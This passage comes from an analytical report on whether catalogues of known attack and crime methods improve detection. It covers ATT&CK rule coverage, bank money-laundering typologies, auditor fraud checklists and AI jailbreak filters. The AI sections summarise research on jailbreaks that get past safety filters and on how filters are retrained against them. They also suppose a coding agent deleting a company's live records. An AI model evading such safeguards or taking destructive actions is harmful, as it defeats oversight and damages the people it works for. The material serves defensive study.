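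MITRE's guidance warns against treating ATT&CK as a bingo card to fill, and one of its staff told the researchers that different labels might even be healthy. That view is reasonable if analysts use labels to explain an alert, but it is less reassuring for buyers. A risk assessment company told the researchers that some buyers take 90% coverage to mean 90% secure.

The study covers only rule sets the researchers could obtain, and leaves out sub-techniques and network-monitoring products. There seems to be no direct replication, but later work has found similar problems with labels. *Rule-ATT&CK Mapper (RAM)* (2025) found that Splunk's labels were incomplete, and that the importance of a technique to a rule depended on who was judging. *Multi-LLM Consensus Framework for Evaluating Banking-Sector NIDS Dataset Coverage of MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) used language models to judge which techniques appeared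 in network attack datasets. It had to exclude 12 of 68 techniques because the models were evenly split between an indirect match and no match.

In October 2025, MITRE tried to narrow the gap between its catalogue and working rules by replacing the general detection notes in ATT&CK with "detection strategies". Each strategy belongs to one technique or sub-technique and typically refers to between one and three analytics, which describe what to look for on a particular platform, such as Windows. A year later, MITRE listed 703 strategies for the 706 techniques and sub-techniques used against company networks. The strategies give defenders a better starting point, but near-complete coverage can still mean little, because the count doesn't measure whether anyone can use the strategies without getting too many false alerts.

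Relabelling rules can also raise coverage. After version 19 of ATT&CK, Elastic told customers that they could map their existing rules to the newly added techniques. This is useful, but it would raise a company's coverage without helping it detect anything new.

*From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026) tests a system that automatically turns reports about hacking groups into Sigma rules. The researchers measure how many of a report's specific indicators and techniques reappear in the rules, which is a good way to find content the system left out. Someone still has to run the rules on real attacks and ordinary activity to find out whether they work.

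### The banks' case against typology coverage

Banks face pressure to show that they have a rule for every published typology. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, argued against this in its July 2024 *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I*. The group complains that banks keep adding red flags and typologies to satisfy supervisors, even when their own data show that these lead to few or no cases worth escalating. It wants banks to concentrate on "crystallised" risks, meaning those that have occurred, and to judge monitoring by how useful its reports are to the authorities.

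The statement cites Germany, whose financial intelligence unit received 337,186 suspicious transaction reports in 2022 and forwarded 15.3% of them to law enforcement. According to the feedback it received, 95% of the resulting cases closed without prosecution. These figures support the complaint that many reports achieve little, though a report can help investigators without leading to a prosecution. Banks also file weak reports to protect themselves from penalties, so the figures don't show that typology coverage caused the problem.

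The Group's members would save money if supervisors accepted fewer rules. They also have millions of customers and long records of past cases, so their own data can show which risks are common. A small bank, by contrast, may never have knowingly seen a case of human trafficking. If it monitored only for risks it had observed, it would learn nothing from other banks' cases.

Even a large bank that stops looking for a method could take the lack of cases as proof that the method isn't a risk. A bank also has no past cases of a method that is new to it.

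The Group anticipates part of this objection by telling banks to keep testing for risks they no longer monitor routinely, and to use exploratory analysis for those they haven't observed. For example, a bank could search for large networks of mule accounts that look normal when each customer is checked separately. The Group also criticises the usual test for missed cases, in which a bank slightly lowers an existing threshold. Lowering a cash deposit threshold from $8,000 to $7,200 might find a few more people who split deposits, but it wouldn't find anyone who used cryptocurrency instead.

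*The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II* (2025), from the Wolfsberg Group of banks, recommends combining rules for well-understood risks with two kinds of machine learning. One learns from past investigations, and the other looks for unusual patterns without labelled examples of crime. The statement's proposed measures still include coverage of high-priority crimes that no other control addresses, along with precision, recall and feedback from the authorities.

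But their measure of recall counts only known cases. If a bank's model catches 80 of 100 known cases but misses another 300 that nobody has noticed, its measured recall is 80% and its true recall is 20%. Exploratory analysis might find some of the 300, but the base-rate problem is even harder there, because most unusual customers are innocent and there are no past cases to help distinguish them from the guilty ones.

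A bank could reduce this work by searching its records once for a new typology before writing a permanent rule. Analysts could look through a year of records for signs of phoenixing, then build a rule only if they found convincing cases. They would need to repeat the search occasionally, because the method might appear later. An AI company could do the same for techniques that only researchers have used, and search again whenever a technique's maturity level in the catalogue rose.

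## Whether typologies improve detection of financial crime

Financial agencies have published typologies for decades, but researchers have rarely tested whether banks that receive them catch more criminals than banks that don't. Most of the evidence comes from agencies that counted reports before and after a publication. Controlled experiments have studied related questions by having auditors look for fraud with and without help, or by having software search simulated payments for laundering.

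### Four possible outcomes

A typology could have four kinds of benefit. The table lists them in order of value, with a possible measure of each.

| Outcome | Possible measure | How the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| More reports | The number of suspicious activity reports about a crime | Banks may be reporting more innocent customers |
| More useful reports | The number and share of reports that help an investigation | Investigators may already have known about the suspect |
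| More offenders caught | Convictions that began with a report | Police may have moved officers from other crimes |
| Less crime | Surveys of victims, or other estimates that don't depend on reports | Offenders may have moved to another method or country |

A typology can do well on one measure and badly on the next. Suppose banks report 100 customers a year for suspected trafficking, and ten of them are traffickers. After an agency publishes a typology, banks report 400 customers, of whom 12 are traffickers. The share of reports that are correct has fallen from 10% to 3%. If the police have time to look into only 100 reports and choose them at random, they will find on average three traffickers instead of ten.

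### Canada's Project Protect

In December 2015, Timea Nagy, a survivor of human trafficking, and a constable from the Royal Canadian Mounted Police spoke at a money laundering conference in Toronto. Peter Warrack, who worked on money laundering at the bank BMO, publicly promised to help and asked other banks and FINTRAC, Canada's financial intelligence unit, to do the same. FINTRAC describes this as the origin of Project Protect, which began in January 2016 and looks for the proceeds of trafficking for sexual exploitation.

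FINTRAC and Canada's major banks wrote a list of indicators together. In parliamentary testimony on openparliament.ca, a FINTRAC official said that police had also contributed and the RCMP had checked whether the indicators would help uncover suspicious transactions. FINTRAC then sent the list to every firm with a duty to report, including casinos and money transfer businesses.

In 2016, these firms sent FINTRAC nearly 2,000 reports connected with the project. This was 350% more than the year before, which implies about 440 similar reports in 2015. They had sent more than 4,200 in 2017 when FINTRAC published its account late that year.

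FINTRAC also gave police more intelligence about human trafficking. It made 19 disclosures in 2015, or fewer than two a month. Between January 2016 and November 2017 it made 270, or almost 12 a month, concerning 534 people. In 2015, 47% of the disclosures responded to information from the police. In the later period, 90% were proactive, meaning they pointed to possible cases the police may not have known about.

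The disclosures are better evidence than the number of reports, because FINTRAC makes a disclosure only when the intelligence meets a legal threshold. There were roughly 23 reports per disclosure both before and after the project began, so the extra reports seem to have been about as useful as the earlier ones. That is encouraging given how much the number of reports grew. But this is only a rough check, because one disclosure can draw on many reports, and FINTRAC could have produced more disclosures by assigning more analysts to trafficking.

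The increase has lasted. FINTRAC (2026) counted 316 trafficking disclosures in the financial year 2024–25, which identified 538 people and supported 26 large police investigations. The project added forced labour in 2023–24, though, so these figures cover more kinds of crime than the earlier ones. They are evidence of more useful reports, but they don't include arrests or convictions, so they can't show how many more traffickers the police caught.

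*Follow the Money* (Chaudhry, Pacaide and Wiebe, 2020), an evaluation from a law clinic at the University of British Columbia, also concluded that the police were receiving more and better information. But it found that reports did not always lead to quick disclosures, and delays can slow investigations and make it harder to collect evidence in time. It recommended that FINTRAC tell banks what became of their reports and check the indicators for bias. A bank that closes the account of someone who fits the indicators may leave a victim with less money and more dependent on the trafficker.

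### Why a before-and-after count is weak evidence

Nobody knows how many reports Canadian banks would have sent in 2016 without the indicators. Nagy's speech and the publicity around the project gave bank staff a reason to look harder for trafficking, even without the list. The number of trafficking incidents recorded by Canadian police had also been rising since 2011, according to FINTRAC's *Updated Indicators* (2021).

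The project also gave staff a term to use in their reports, which made the reports easier to count. Suppose banks file 1,000 reports of trafficking-related activity in each of two years. In the first year, staff mention trafficking in 200 of them and describe the rest as unexplained cash deposits. In the second year, after training, they mention it in 900. The number of reports that mention trafficking rises by 350%, although the banks reported the same behaviour equally often in both years.

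FINTRAC could check for this by taking a random sample of reports from 2015 and 2016, hiding the dates, and having analysts apply one definition of trafficking to all of them. It could also check whether reports about other crimes rose in the same period. Chaudhry and colleagues recommended adding a checkbox for trafficking to the reporting form. This would make future counts more consistent, but they would probably jump again in the year the box was added.

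Revised indicators can also inherit the bias of earlier cases. For its 2021 update, FINTRAC analysed about 100,000 transactions from trafficking disclosures made between 2018 and 2020. It added signs such as frequent small payments for parking, and attempts to access one woman's bank account from several phone numbers. Nearly all the victims in the sample had provided sexual services at hotels and similar places. But the 2016 indicators had helped produce many of those disclosures, so trafficking in private homes may be underrepresented in the sample.

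### Australia's 945% increase

Australia has reported an even larger rise. AUSTRAC's *Fighting child exploitation, through strong partnerships* gives a 945% increase in reports of suspected child-related offending since the Fintel Alliance was founded. The alliance published its indicators of this offending later, alongside the results announced in AUSTRAC's *Fintel Alliance reveals financial crime-fighting results in 2018-19*. The indicators may therefore not explain the whole increase, since some of it may have happened before most banks had them.

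AUSTRAC gives the 945% increase without the starting number of reports. It could be a rise from 2,000 reports to 20,900, or from 20 to 209, which a few enthusiastic analysts at one bank could produce.

AUSTRAC also says that reports have improved and now refer to several indicators at once, which it asks for in *Combating the Sexual Exploitation of Children for Financial Gain* (2022), a later version of the guide. Such reports should be more useful to investigators, but staff may also have learned to use the guide's vocabulary for customers they would have reported anyway.

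Some Australian work has come closer to catching offenders. AUSTRAC's *Fintel Alliance identifies buyers Australian produced child exploitation material* describes three days on which analysts from eight banks, guided by AUSTRAC specialists, searched transaction data together and referred ten people to the police. Those referrals may not have led to arrests. The banks also had expert help and one another's data as well as indicators, so the result doesn't show what a bank could do with the published guide alone.

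Report counts also change with an agency's priorities. Banks sent 8,433 reports related to the Fintel Alliance's work in 2022–23, up from 5,348 the year before, according to AUSTRAC's *Fintel Alliance 2022-23 Annual Report Extract* (2023). But the alliance also turned from fraud against government support programmes to other crimes in 2022–23, so the 58% rise is weak evidence about whether detection improved.

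### What became of 882,185 Italian reports

*What Do Suspicious Transaction Reports Actually Capture?* (Aziani and Nazzari, 2023) examines what happened to reports after banks and other firms sent them to Italy's financial intelligence unit. The unit adds its own analysis to each report and passes it to investigators, mainly the Guardia di Finanza, a police force for economic crime. From 2009 to 2020, the Guardia analysed 882,185 reports and set aside almost half as irrelevant to any investigation.

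About one report in 19 helped an existing criminal investigation, and about one in 100 led to new criminal proceedings. Aziani and Nazzari suggest that one reason for the difference is that an investigation can prompt a bank to report the suspect. Such a report may add useful detail, but investigators already knew of the suspect.

Of the new proceedings, 87.6% concerned crimes other than money laundering, such as fraud, tax evasion and loansharking. This isn't necessarily a failure, because a report that leads police to a loan shark is still useful. But it means that a suspicious transaction report is weak evidence of a particular laundering method, so an agency that derives typologies from reports, as FinCEN does in its trend analyses, should check how some of the cases ended.

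The Italian figures also show quality falling as volume rose. In 2012 the police analysed 17,245 reports and judged 71% of them relevant. In 2017, while clearing a backlog, they analysed 147,436 and judged only 19% relevant. The number of relevant reports still rose, from about 12,000 to 28,000, but the police also had to read about 119,000 that were not relevant. Between 2010 and 2014, the share of laundering investigations that began with a report fell from about 30% to 9%. Banks may have been reporting too much for fear of fines, or the police may not have had enough people to keep up. Aziani and Nazzari had too few years of data to separate these explanations.

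These results cover Italy's whole reporting system, so they don't isolate the effect of typologies. Banks send reports because of published indicators, their own software, a clerk's suspicion or a news story, and the national totals combine them all. One report in 19 would be an impressive result only if the rate without typologies were much lower, such as one in 40. If banks named the indicator that prompted each report, the financial intelligence unit could at least compare the indicators with one another.

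There is even less evidence on whether reporting reduces crime. Aziani and Nazzari cite a study of Italian provinces by dalla Pellegrina and colleagues (2020), in which a 1% increase in reports, relative to the size of the local economy, was associated with a 0.31% fall in the number of laundering cases police recorded. Reporting may have deterred launderers, or they may have moved to other provinces or found methods that the police didn't notice. By contrast, Collin and colleagues' study of the American property orders found no overall effect on purchases, and neither study tested a typology.

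### Experiments with fraud checklists

Auditors' professional standards include lists of red flags for fraud. Researchers can give a list to some auditors but not others and compare their answers on the same case. This gives better evidence of cause and effect than any of the national figures.

Auditors' opinions of red flags are a poor substitute for such a test. Moyes (2007), in *The Differences In Perceived Level Of Fraud-Detecting Effectiveness Of SAS No. 99*, describes an early study by Pincus (1989), in which about half of the auditors said they used red flag questionnaires. Only those who had used red flags considered them very effective. They may have learned from experience that the lists work, or they may trust a familiar tool.

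NC State University's *Study IDs Best 'Red Flags' Auditors Can Use to Spot Financial Fraud* describes research by Joe Brazel and two colleagues. They asked 30 auditors which comparisons they use to look for fraud, then tested those comparisons on 429 confirmed frauds from 1994 to 2014 and on companies that had not committed fraud. The two most popular comparisons used only a company's own accounts, such as this year's revenue against last year's, and neither was a good indicator. The best indicator was a less common one, whether a company's revenue was growing much faster than its industry's. An indicator can therefore be widely used for years without anyone noticing that it works badly.

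Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, tested whether checklists help auditors assess fraud risk and plan audits. They gave 69 auditors a case that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had pursued as fraud. Some auditors received a standard risk checklist and, independently, some received a standard list of audit procedures. Auditors with the risk checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than those without it, although the company was fraudulent. Those with the standard procedures planned a less effective search for the fraud, judged against a benchmark validated by a panel of experts.

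The experiment used only one case, a fraud, so it couldn't show whether checklists also lower the risk ratings of honest companies, which would save auditors some needless work. But missing a fraud is usually a more serious mistake than doing that extra work.

A checklist could lead auditors to underestimate the risk of fraud. Suppose a company shows three of the 25 signs on a list. An auditor who ticks "no" 22 times may come to see the company as mostly safe, even if the three signs are alarming. Psychologists call this dilution, because irrelevant information weakens the effect of relevant information. Wood's *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect* reports an experiment in which irrelevant details made senior auditors lower their fraud assessments. The effect was stronger among those using a decision aid.

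The other problem is that an auditor who checks all 25 signs has done what the form requires and may not look for others. A list is therefore most dangerous when offenders have found a new method. It still makes auditors less likely to forget the signs it includes, which helps most when offenders keep using the recorded methods.

### Training, a single cue and stories

Other kinds of help have had better results. Bierstaker, Hunton and Thibodeau (2012), in *Does Fraud Training Help Auditors Identify Fraud Risk Factors?*, studied 369 auditors on a 64-hour training course. During one half-hour, 143 learned about fraud risk while the other 226 learned about internal controls. The auditors with fraud training then identified significantly more red flags. This is a large effect for so little teaching but, as with sending more reports, identifying more red flags doesn't show that the auditors became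 better at telling fraudulent companies from honest ones.

Hobson, Mayew and colleagues (2017) did test this in *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives*, with 31 auditors who had an average of 24 years' experience. Each auditor read or listened to question-and-answer sessions between financial analysts and the chief executives of four companies, and judged whether each company was committing fraud. The companies came from a set of ten, half of them fraudulent. The researchers told about half the auditors that people often feel uneasy when they lie, and that this unease can be a sign of deception.

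| | Auditors not told of the cue | Auditors told of the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent companies judged correctly | 43% | 70% |
| Honest companies judged correctly | 83% | 72% |

The improvement in accuracy on fraudulent companies was statistically significant. The fall in accuracy on honest companies was not, but with only 121 judgements, the study could easily have missed a real increase in false alarms. If the rates in the table are right and 50 of every 1,000 companies commit fraud, auditors without the cue would catch about 22 frauds and wrongly suspect 162 honest companies, while auditors with the cue would catch 35 and wrongly suspect 266. About 12% of suspicions would be correct in both cases.

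More detailed results suggest that the cue helped auditors identify statements related to the fraud, not just become more suspicious overall. Hobson and colleagues asked the auditors to mark passages that worried them. In the fraudulent companies' answers, auditors who knew the cue marked 32% of the sentences related to the fraud, compared with 21% for the others. Both groups marked about 15% to 16% of the unrelated sentences.

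However, the researchers had chosen the recordings partly by how uneasy the executives sounded. A computer measure of vocal discomfort correctly identified whether the company was fraudulent or honest in eight of the ten. The cue was therefore likely to work better in the experiment than on a random set of companies. It also didn't help accounting students in a separate experiment. Those told of the cue judged 47% of fraudulent companies correctly, compared with 50% for those not told.

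Stories may help less experienced auditors assess fraud risk. In two experiments that Thibodeau helped run and summarises in *Fraud Risk Assessment*, auditors assessed fraud risk better after reading a one-page account of a real SEC case than with a traditional checklist. A story shows how the signs fit together, which a list leaves the reader to work out. *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations* similarly reports that auditors identified more of the relevant fraud risks when asked to connect the red flags they had found with what the company's managers were trying to achieve.

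It is unclear how far these findings apply to banks. Dilution shouldn't affect a detection rule, because software checks every sign on a list, even after 22 negative answers. But people still decide which alerts to report, and they may have only a few minutes for each. The experiments suggest that an agency should give these analysts a short case with a few strong signs and an explanation of what the offender is trying to do. A list of 50 indicators is better suited to the people who write the rules.

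### Project Hertha

Software can also be used to compare detection with and without examples of a method. In *Project Hertha* (2025), the Bank of England and the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, tested whether the operator of a payment system could help banks find laundering. The operator can see transfers among all the banks, while each bank knows more about its own customers.

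The researchers generated artificial data on 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions, designed to resemble a year of British retail payments. About 1% of the accounts took part in laundering. The data included 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, which the researchers call typologies. For seven of these types, they trained the models on nine months of labelled examples and tested them on the next three months. They withheld all examples of the other three types. Each model then flagged the 1% of accounts it rated riskiest.

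| Laundering accounts found | Banks alone | Banks with risk scores from the payment system |
|---|---|---|
| Seven known typologies | 52% | 57% |
| Three withheld typologies | 33% | 41% |

Precision was similar to these figures, since the models flagged about as many accounts as there were launderers. Many real banks have far lower precision. The payment system's scores helped more with unfamiliar schemes than with known ones, and helped most with schemes that spread money over many accounts at different banks.

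The comparison between rows matters more for typologies. Banks working alone found 52% of the accounts in known schemes and 33% in withheld ones, so a method seems much easier to find when the model has examples of it. But the rows cover different schemes, and the withheld ones may have been harder to find. A better test would train two models, one with examples of a typology and one without, and compare how well they find it.

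Models trained on the seven known typologies did much better on the three withheld ones than models with no examples. Using the payment system's data, a trained model found 31% of the accounts in withheld schemes, while a model that only looked for unusual behaviour found 5%. This may be partly because one withheld scheme moved money through a network with the same basic shape, a "stack", as a known scheme. A catalogue of known methods may therefore help detect new ones, as long as they resemble something in it.

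The data are artificial, so these percentages can't be used to predict what a real bank would find. The researchers based the laundering schemes on published reports, academic work and expert advice, so the simulated criminals behaved as experts believe criminals do. The labels were also perfect, whereas a real bank knows about only some of its launderers. The software learned from labelled accounts, which a typology published as a few pages of text doesn't provide, so the experiment is better evidence for sharing data on past cases than for publishing descriptions of them.

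### A trial that could settle the question

An agency usually sends its indicators to all banks at once, which leaves no bank without them for comparison. It could release them in stages instead. Suppose 40 banks are due to receive indicators for a newly discovered method. The agency draws lots to divide the banks into four groups of ten, and sends the indicators to one more group every three months. For nine months, only some of the banks have the indicators, while the same news and changes in crime affect them all.

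Analysts at the agency would read the reports from every bank and apply one definition of the method, without knowing which banks had the indicators. This would keep them from mistaking the use of a new label for the method for better detection. They would count useful reports per million customers as well as the share of reports that were useful, because a typology could increase the number of both useful and useless reports.

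To estimate recall, the agency would need to know about some offenders from another source. For trafficking, it could take suspects whom the police had identified through victims and check what share had already been reported by their banks. If the indicators work, banks that had them should have reported a larger share of these suspects than banks that didn't.

The trial would need many reports. If one in 100 reports normally leads to new proceedings, as in Italy, the agency would need about 2,300 reports from banks with the indicators and 2,300 from banks without them to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. If one in 19 normally helps an existing investigation, it would need only about 400 from each group to have the same chance of detecting a doubling. Both numbers would be higher in practice because reports from the same bank tend to be similar. Project Protect produced nearly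 2,000 reports in its first year, so a trial of that size could probably have tested whether more reports helped existing investigations, but not whether more led to new proceedings.

The agency doesn't know whether the indicators work. If it knew that they did, delaying them for a crime as serious as trafficking would be hard to defend. Some banks already wait for certain material, because partnerships such as the Fintel Alliance give it to selected members first. Drawing lots to decide which banks receive the indicators first would therefore add little delay. A harder problem is that banks might pass the indicators on, or offenders might move their accounts to banks that are still waiting, and either would distort the comparison.

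In a country where a few large banks hold most of the accounts, groups of banks chosen by lot could also differ greatly. The agency could instead prepare 20 typologies, publish ten chosen by lot immediately and the other ten a year later, and compare how many offenders banks reported for each method during that year. This would also account for any help publication gives offenders, because those who read about their own method and changed it would not be counted.

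## Whether recorded attacks improve detection of AI misuse

A catalogue of recorded attacks can give developers examples to train a detector on, attacks to test it with, or common names for what it finds. There is good evidence that training on recorded attacks improves detection, at least of similar attacks. There is less evidence that testing with them does, and almost none that common names do.

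Most of the research is about jailbreaks, messages that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Researchers can produce thousands of them and quickly check whether each one worked. Fraudsters who make ordinary-looking requests are harder to study, and results for jailbreaks may not apply to them.

### Learning from one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of how well an AI company can block jailbreaks similar to one it has already noticed. They assumed that the company can't stop every new jailbreak but can notice one soon after it works.

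The researchers chose six jailbreak strategies and three language models, each with a filter that checks messages before the model answers. For each strategy, the defenders saw a few successful examples. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers used these and some harmless messages to update the defence. Of the five ways they tried to update it, retraining the filter worked best.

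Retraining the filter using one example of each attack strategy cut the success rate of similar attacks by 99.6% and that of unfamiliar variants by 93.6%. Refusals of harmless messages rose only slightly, because the researchers adjusted the filter's threshold to keep them steady.

Much of the benefit came from the imitations. About 12% of attacks succeeded when the filter trained only on the original examples, repeated many times, compared with 1.3% when it also trained on the imitations. A catalogue entry with one complete example could therefore be very useful to people building detectors, though editors might show the example only to members. Peng and colleagues didn't test how well a written description would work without an example.

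The unfamiliar attacks were all variants of the same six strategies, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when someone invents a new strategy. It also assumes the company notices the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues warn that this approach may be inadequate when a single harmful answer could do serious damage.

### Attacks that change over time

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless messages from February to December 2023 and put the attacks in date order. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks simulate daily use, based on how popular each one was on a website at the time. The researchers trained one detector on the first month only and retrained another every week. With both set to flag 0.1% of harmless messages, the first caught 95.8% of jailbreaks and the second caught 99.7%.

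The weekly updates worked without a catalogue. The detector labelled each week's messages itself, trained on those labels, and did as well as one trained on correct labels. Self-labelling worked because popular jailbreaks changed gradually in 2023. Correct labels mattered more when the detector started with only a week of labelled examples. In that case, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks using its own labels and 99.8% using correct ones, at a false alarm rate of 0.3%.

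Neither kind of label would help with an attack that never appeared in the data. The updated detector caught only 10% and 14% of successful attacks from two families that were not in the data. A separate system caught 51% and 79% by checking whether a suspicious message also made a model answer other harmful requests, instead of judging the message by its wording. But it flagged about 1% of harmless messages, so Piet and colleagues see it mainly as a way to find new attacks for analysts, who could then add them to the training data.

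Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector. Peng and colleagues point out that defences tuned to known attacks often fail when attackers can study and adapt to them, in some cases within hours of release.

### Before and after at Sangfor

The most useful evidence from a working product comes from Sangfor, a Chinese technology company that sells a filter for AI systems. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company updated the filter for six new threats between April and June 2026. Three were jailbreak techniques and three were harmful subjects that the filter's training had not covered.

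For each threat, staff confirmed the problem and supplied at least 30 examples. Language models used these to write about 4,000 harmful and harmless messages, and Sangfor retrained the filter on a selection of them. An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours under the old manual process.

The researchers measured each version with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

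F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect score is 100. Because Sangfor added the threats one at a time, the scores show how much the filter gained from examples of other threats and how much from examples of the threat itself:

| Threat | Original filter | Last version without its examples | First version with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about territory | 22 | 25 | 99 |
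| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61 | 70 | 99 |
| Help with gambling | 52 | 60 | 99 |
| A jailbreak technique | 84 | 87 | 98 |
| Another jailbreak technique | 58 | 69 | 97 |

Adding examples of other threats raised the scores by 3 to 11 points, and then adding examples of the threat itself raised them by a further 11 to 74. The scores also rose on attacks the researchers reproduced from other people's work on the same jailbreak techniques, so the filter wasn't just memorising Sangfor's own traffic.

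Sangfor studied these threats because they had got past its filter, so starting scores were likely to be low. A typical catalogue entry would probably improve detection less, because some entries describe attacks that a filter already catches.

A higher F1 score can also reflect better recall, fewer false alarms, or both. For gambling, recall rose from 43% to 99%. For the first jailbreak technique in the table, recall barely changed, but false alarms fell from 67% of harmless test messages to 1.7%. The original filter had been blocking almost everything written in that style. Fixing this required harmless messages that resembled the attack, so a catalogue should keep examples of these too.

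People had to notice some of the threats first. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a rival system that adapts to new jailbreaks. In tests by Ming and colleagues, it never reacted to the two kinds of misinformation, because it is designed to detect unusual messages and these looked ordinary. Customers can report what such a system misses. For example, a bank might complain that a filter lets gambling requests through.

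### Filters trained on written rules

A filter can also work well without training on recorded attacks. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block help with making chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is allowed.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version also increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and required 23.7% more computation. The next version refused 0.05% of harmless requests and required about 1% more computation. It needs less because a lightweight check of the model's internal activity screens every conversation, and only suspicious ones go to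 a larger classifier.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, had people try to defeat different designs. They counted a weakness as high-risk if exploiting it produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Testers found 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the older design, and one in 198,000 attempts against the new one. The new design is probably stronger, but with so few weaknesses found, it would do at least this well about 15% of the time even if the two were equally strong.

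Recorded attacks helped in other ways. Earlier tests had found two kinds of attack that got past the older design, so Anthropic had one classifier read each request together with its answer. For an intermediate version, Cunningham and colleagues also set the threshold of the first check so that it flagged the vast majority of a collection of past attacks.

### Recorded attacks as tests

A list of past attacks lets developers check that an old weakness hasn't returned. Sangfor releases a new version of its filter only if it scores at least 95 on the latest threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. In the fifth round, the first attempt scored 93.5. Extra training on all the recorded threats raised this to 98.4 and improved the scores on the four earlier threats.

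The extra training also lowered the score on the sixth threat, which Sangfor had not yet added, from 73 to 69. This is one case and the drop could be chance, but tests using only recorded threats would not have shown it.

Filters can also do much better on public attacks than on new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available filters on 1,300 messages from public collections and 145 new ones. The filter with the best overall score classified 91.0% of the public messages correctly, but 33.8% of the new ones. For another filter, the difference was 6.5 percentage points.

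Young suggests that some developers may have trained their filters on the public messages. But the new messages also differed in style, and 135 of the 145 were harmful, whereas the public set included hundreds of harmless messages, which even a filter that blocks nothing would classify correctly. These differences may explain part of the gap.

*AdaptiveGuard* avoids some of this problem by using the same 100 harmful requests throughout its test. A well-known filter blocked 72% of them in plain form, but substantially fewer after the researchers applied three jailbreak techniques that the filter's training had not included.

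### Whether a common name helps

Consistent names for attack techniques can help a company decide which detectors to build. Guru and colleagues used ATT&CK labels to compare what people had asked Claude to do from 832 banned accounts. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move between computers inside a victim's network had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. Anthropic then expanded its detectors to look for techniques associated with high scores.

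Anthropic could have made the same comparison with private labels if it applied them consistently. A shared name should matter more when two organisations combine their records, but none of the work cited here measures whether this improves detection. The benefit may be small for now because existing labels are often inconsistent or missing.

A small experiment could measure how much common labels help analysts find cases that use the same method. Analysts at two companies would receive the same set of cases, with labels on a random half, and try to match those that share a method. Researchers would compare how many correct matches the analysts made, and how long they took, with and without the labels.

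### What AI companies say about their own detectors

AI companies say they learn from recorded misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that its safety teams use information from the cases they disrupt to improve detection. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the company used what it learned from each case to strengthen its safeguards. These statements are plausible, but they don't include a figure for how many more cases the companies now catch.

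We can't tell from the number of banned accounts whether recorded attacks improve detection, either. In Guru and colleagues' study, the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection by Anthropic may have contributed to the rise.

Apart from Sangfor's figures, none of the work cited here compares detection rates before and after an AI company recorded a pattern. A company could publish such a comparison without revealing its methods by setting aside some recorded cases, running the old and new detectors on them, and reporting each detector's recall and false alarm rate. Sangfor has even released its test messages.

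Regularly testing a detector on recorded cases might also reveal when it has stopped working. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers.

### Failures without an adversary

The 2021 paper that introduced the AI Incident Database has "Preventing repeated real world AI failures" in its title. Sidhu and colleagues caution that collecting incident information does not reduce risk by itself. None of the work cited here shows that an incident database has prevented a repeat failure, or tests whether checks built from past incidents catch the same failures in new models. Such studies may exist, and some companies may run these checks privately.

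If a coding agent deletes a company's live customer records, an engineer could recreate the situation with dummy records and run it on the same model. If the agent never deletes the dummy records, the test has probably left out something important. Once the test reproduces the failure, the engineer can use it on new models, changing the details each time so that a model can't pass just because it trained on a published version.

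Detecting rare failures requires many runs. If a model deletes the records in 1% of runs, there is a 63% chance of seeing the failure at least once in 100 runs, and a 95% chance in 300. The engineer would also need to check whether models that pass the test cause fewer such incidents in real use.

### A frozen-catalogue test

A better test of whether a catalogue improves detection would compare detectors built with and without it, using only cases that appear later. Project Hertha withheld some laundering schemes for a similar reason, but its data were artificial. An AI company could run the test on real misuse:

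1. Freeze the catalogue on a chosen date, and start from a model whose training data ends before then. Otherwise the model may already have read about later attacks.
2. Build two detectors from that model, with the same written rules and the same number of training examples. Generate one detector's examples from the rules alone, and include catalogue cases in the other's.
3. Set each detector's threshold so that it flags 0.1% of harmless conversations from before the date.
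4. Collect misuse from the next six months, using complaints, police information and random checks as well as alerts. A collection based only on alerts would leave out cases that both detectors missed.
5. Have two analysts decide whether each case belongs to a type in the frozen catalogue, without knowing which detector flagged it.

The results might look like this invented example, with 200 later cases of known types, 50 of new types and a million harmless conversations:

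| | Without the catalogue | With the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Known types caught | 120 (60%) | 170 (85%) |
| New types caught | 15 (30%) | 16 (32%) |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 1,000 (0.10%) | 1,200 (0.12%) |

With the catalogue, the company catches 51 more cases but raises 200 more false alarms, or about four for each extra case. Overall recall rises from 54% to 74%, but nearly all of the gain comes from known types. If 200 of the 250 cases were of new types, overall recall with the same detectors would rise from 36% to 43%. A company that published only the overall figure could therefore make its detector look better or worse just by changing the mix of cases.

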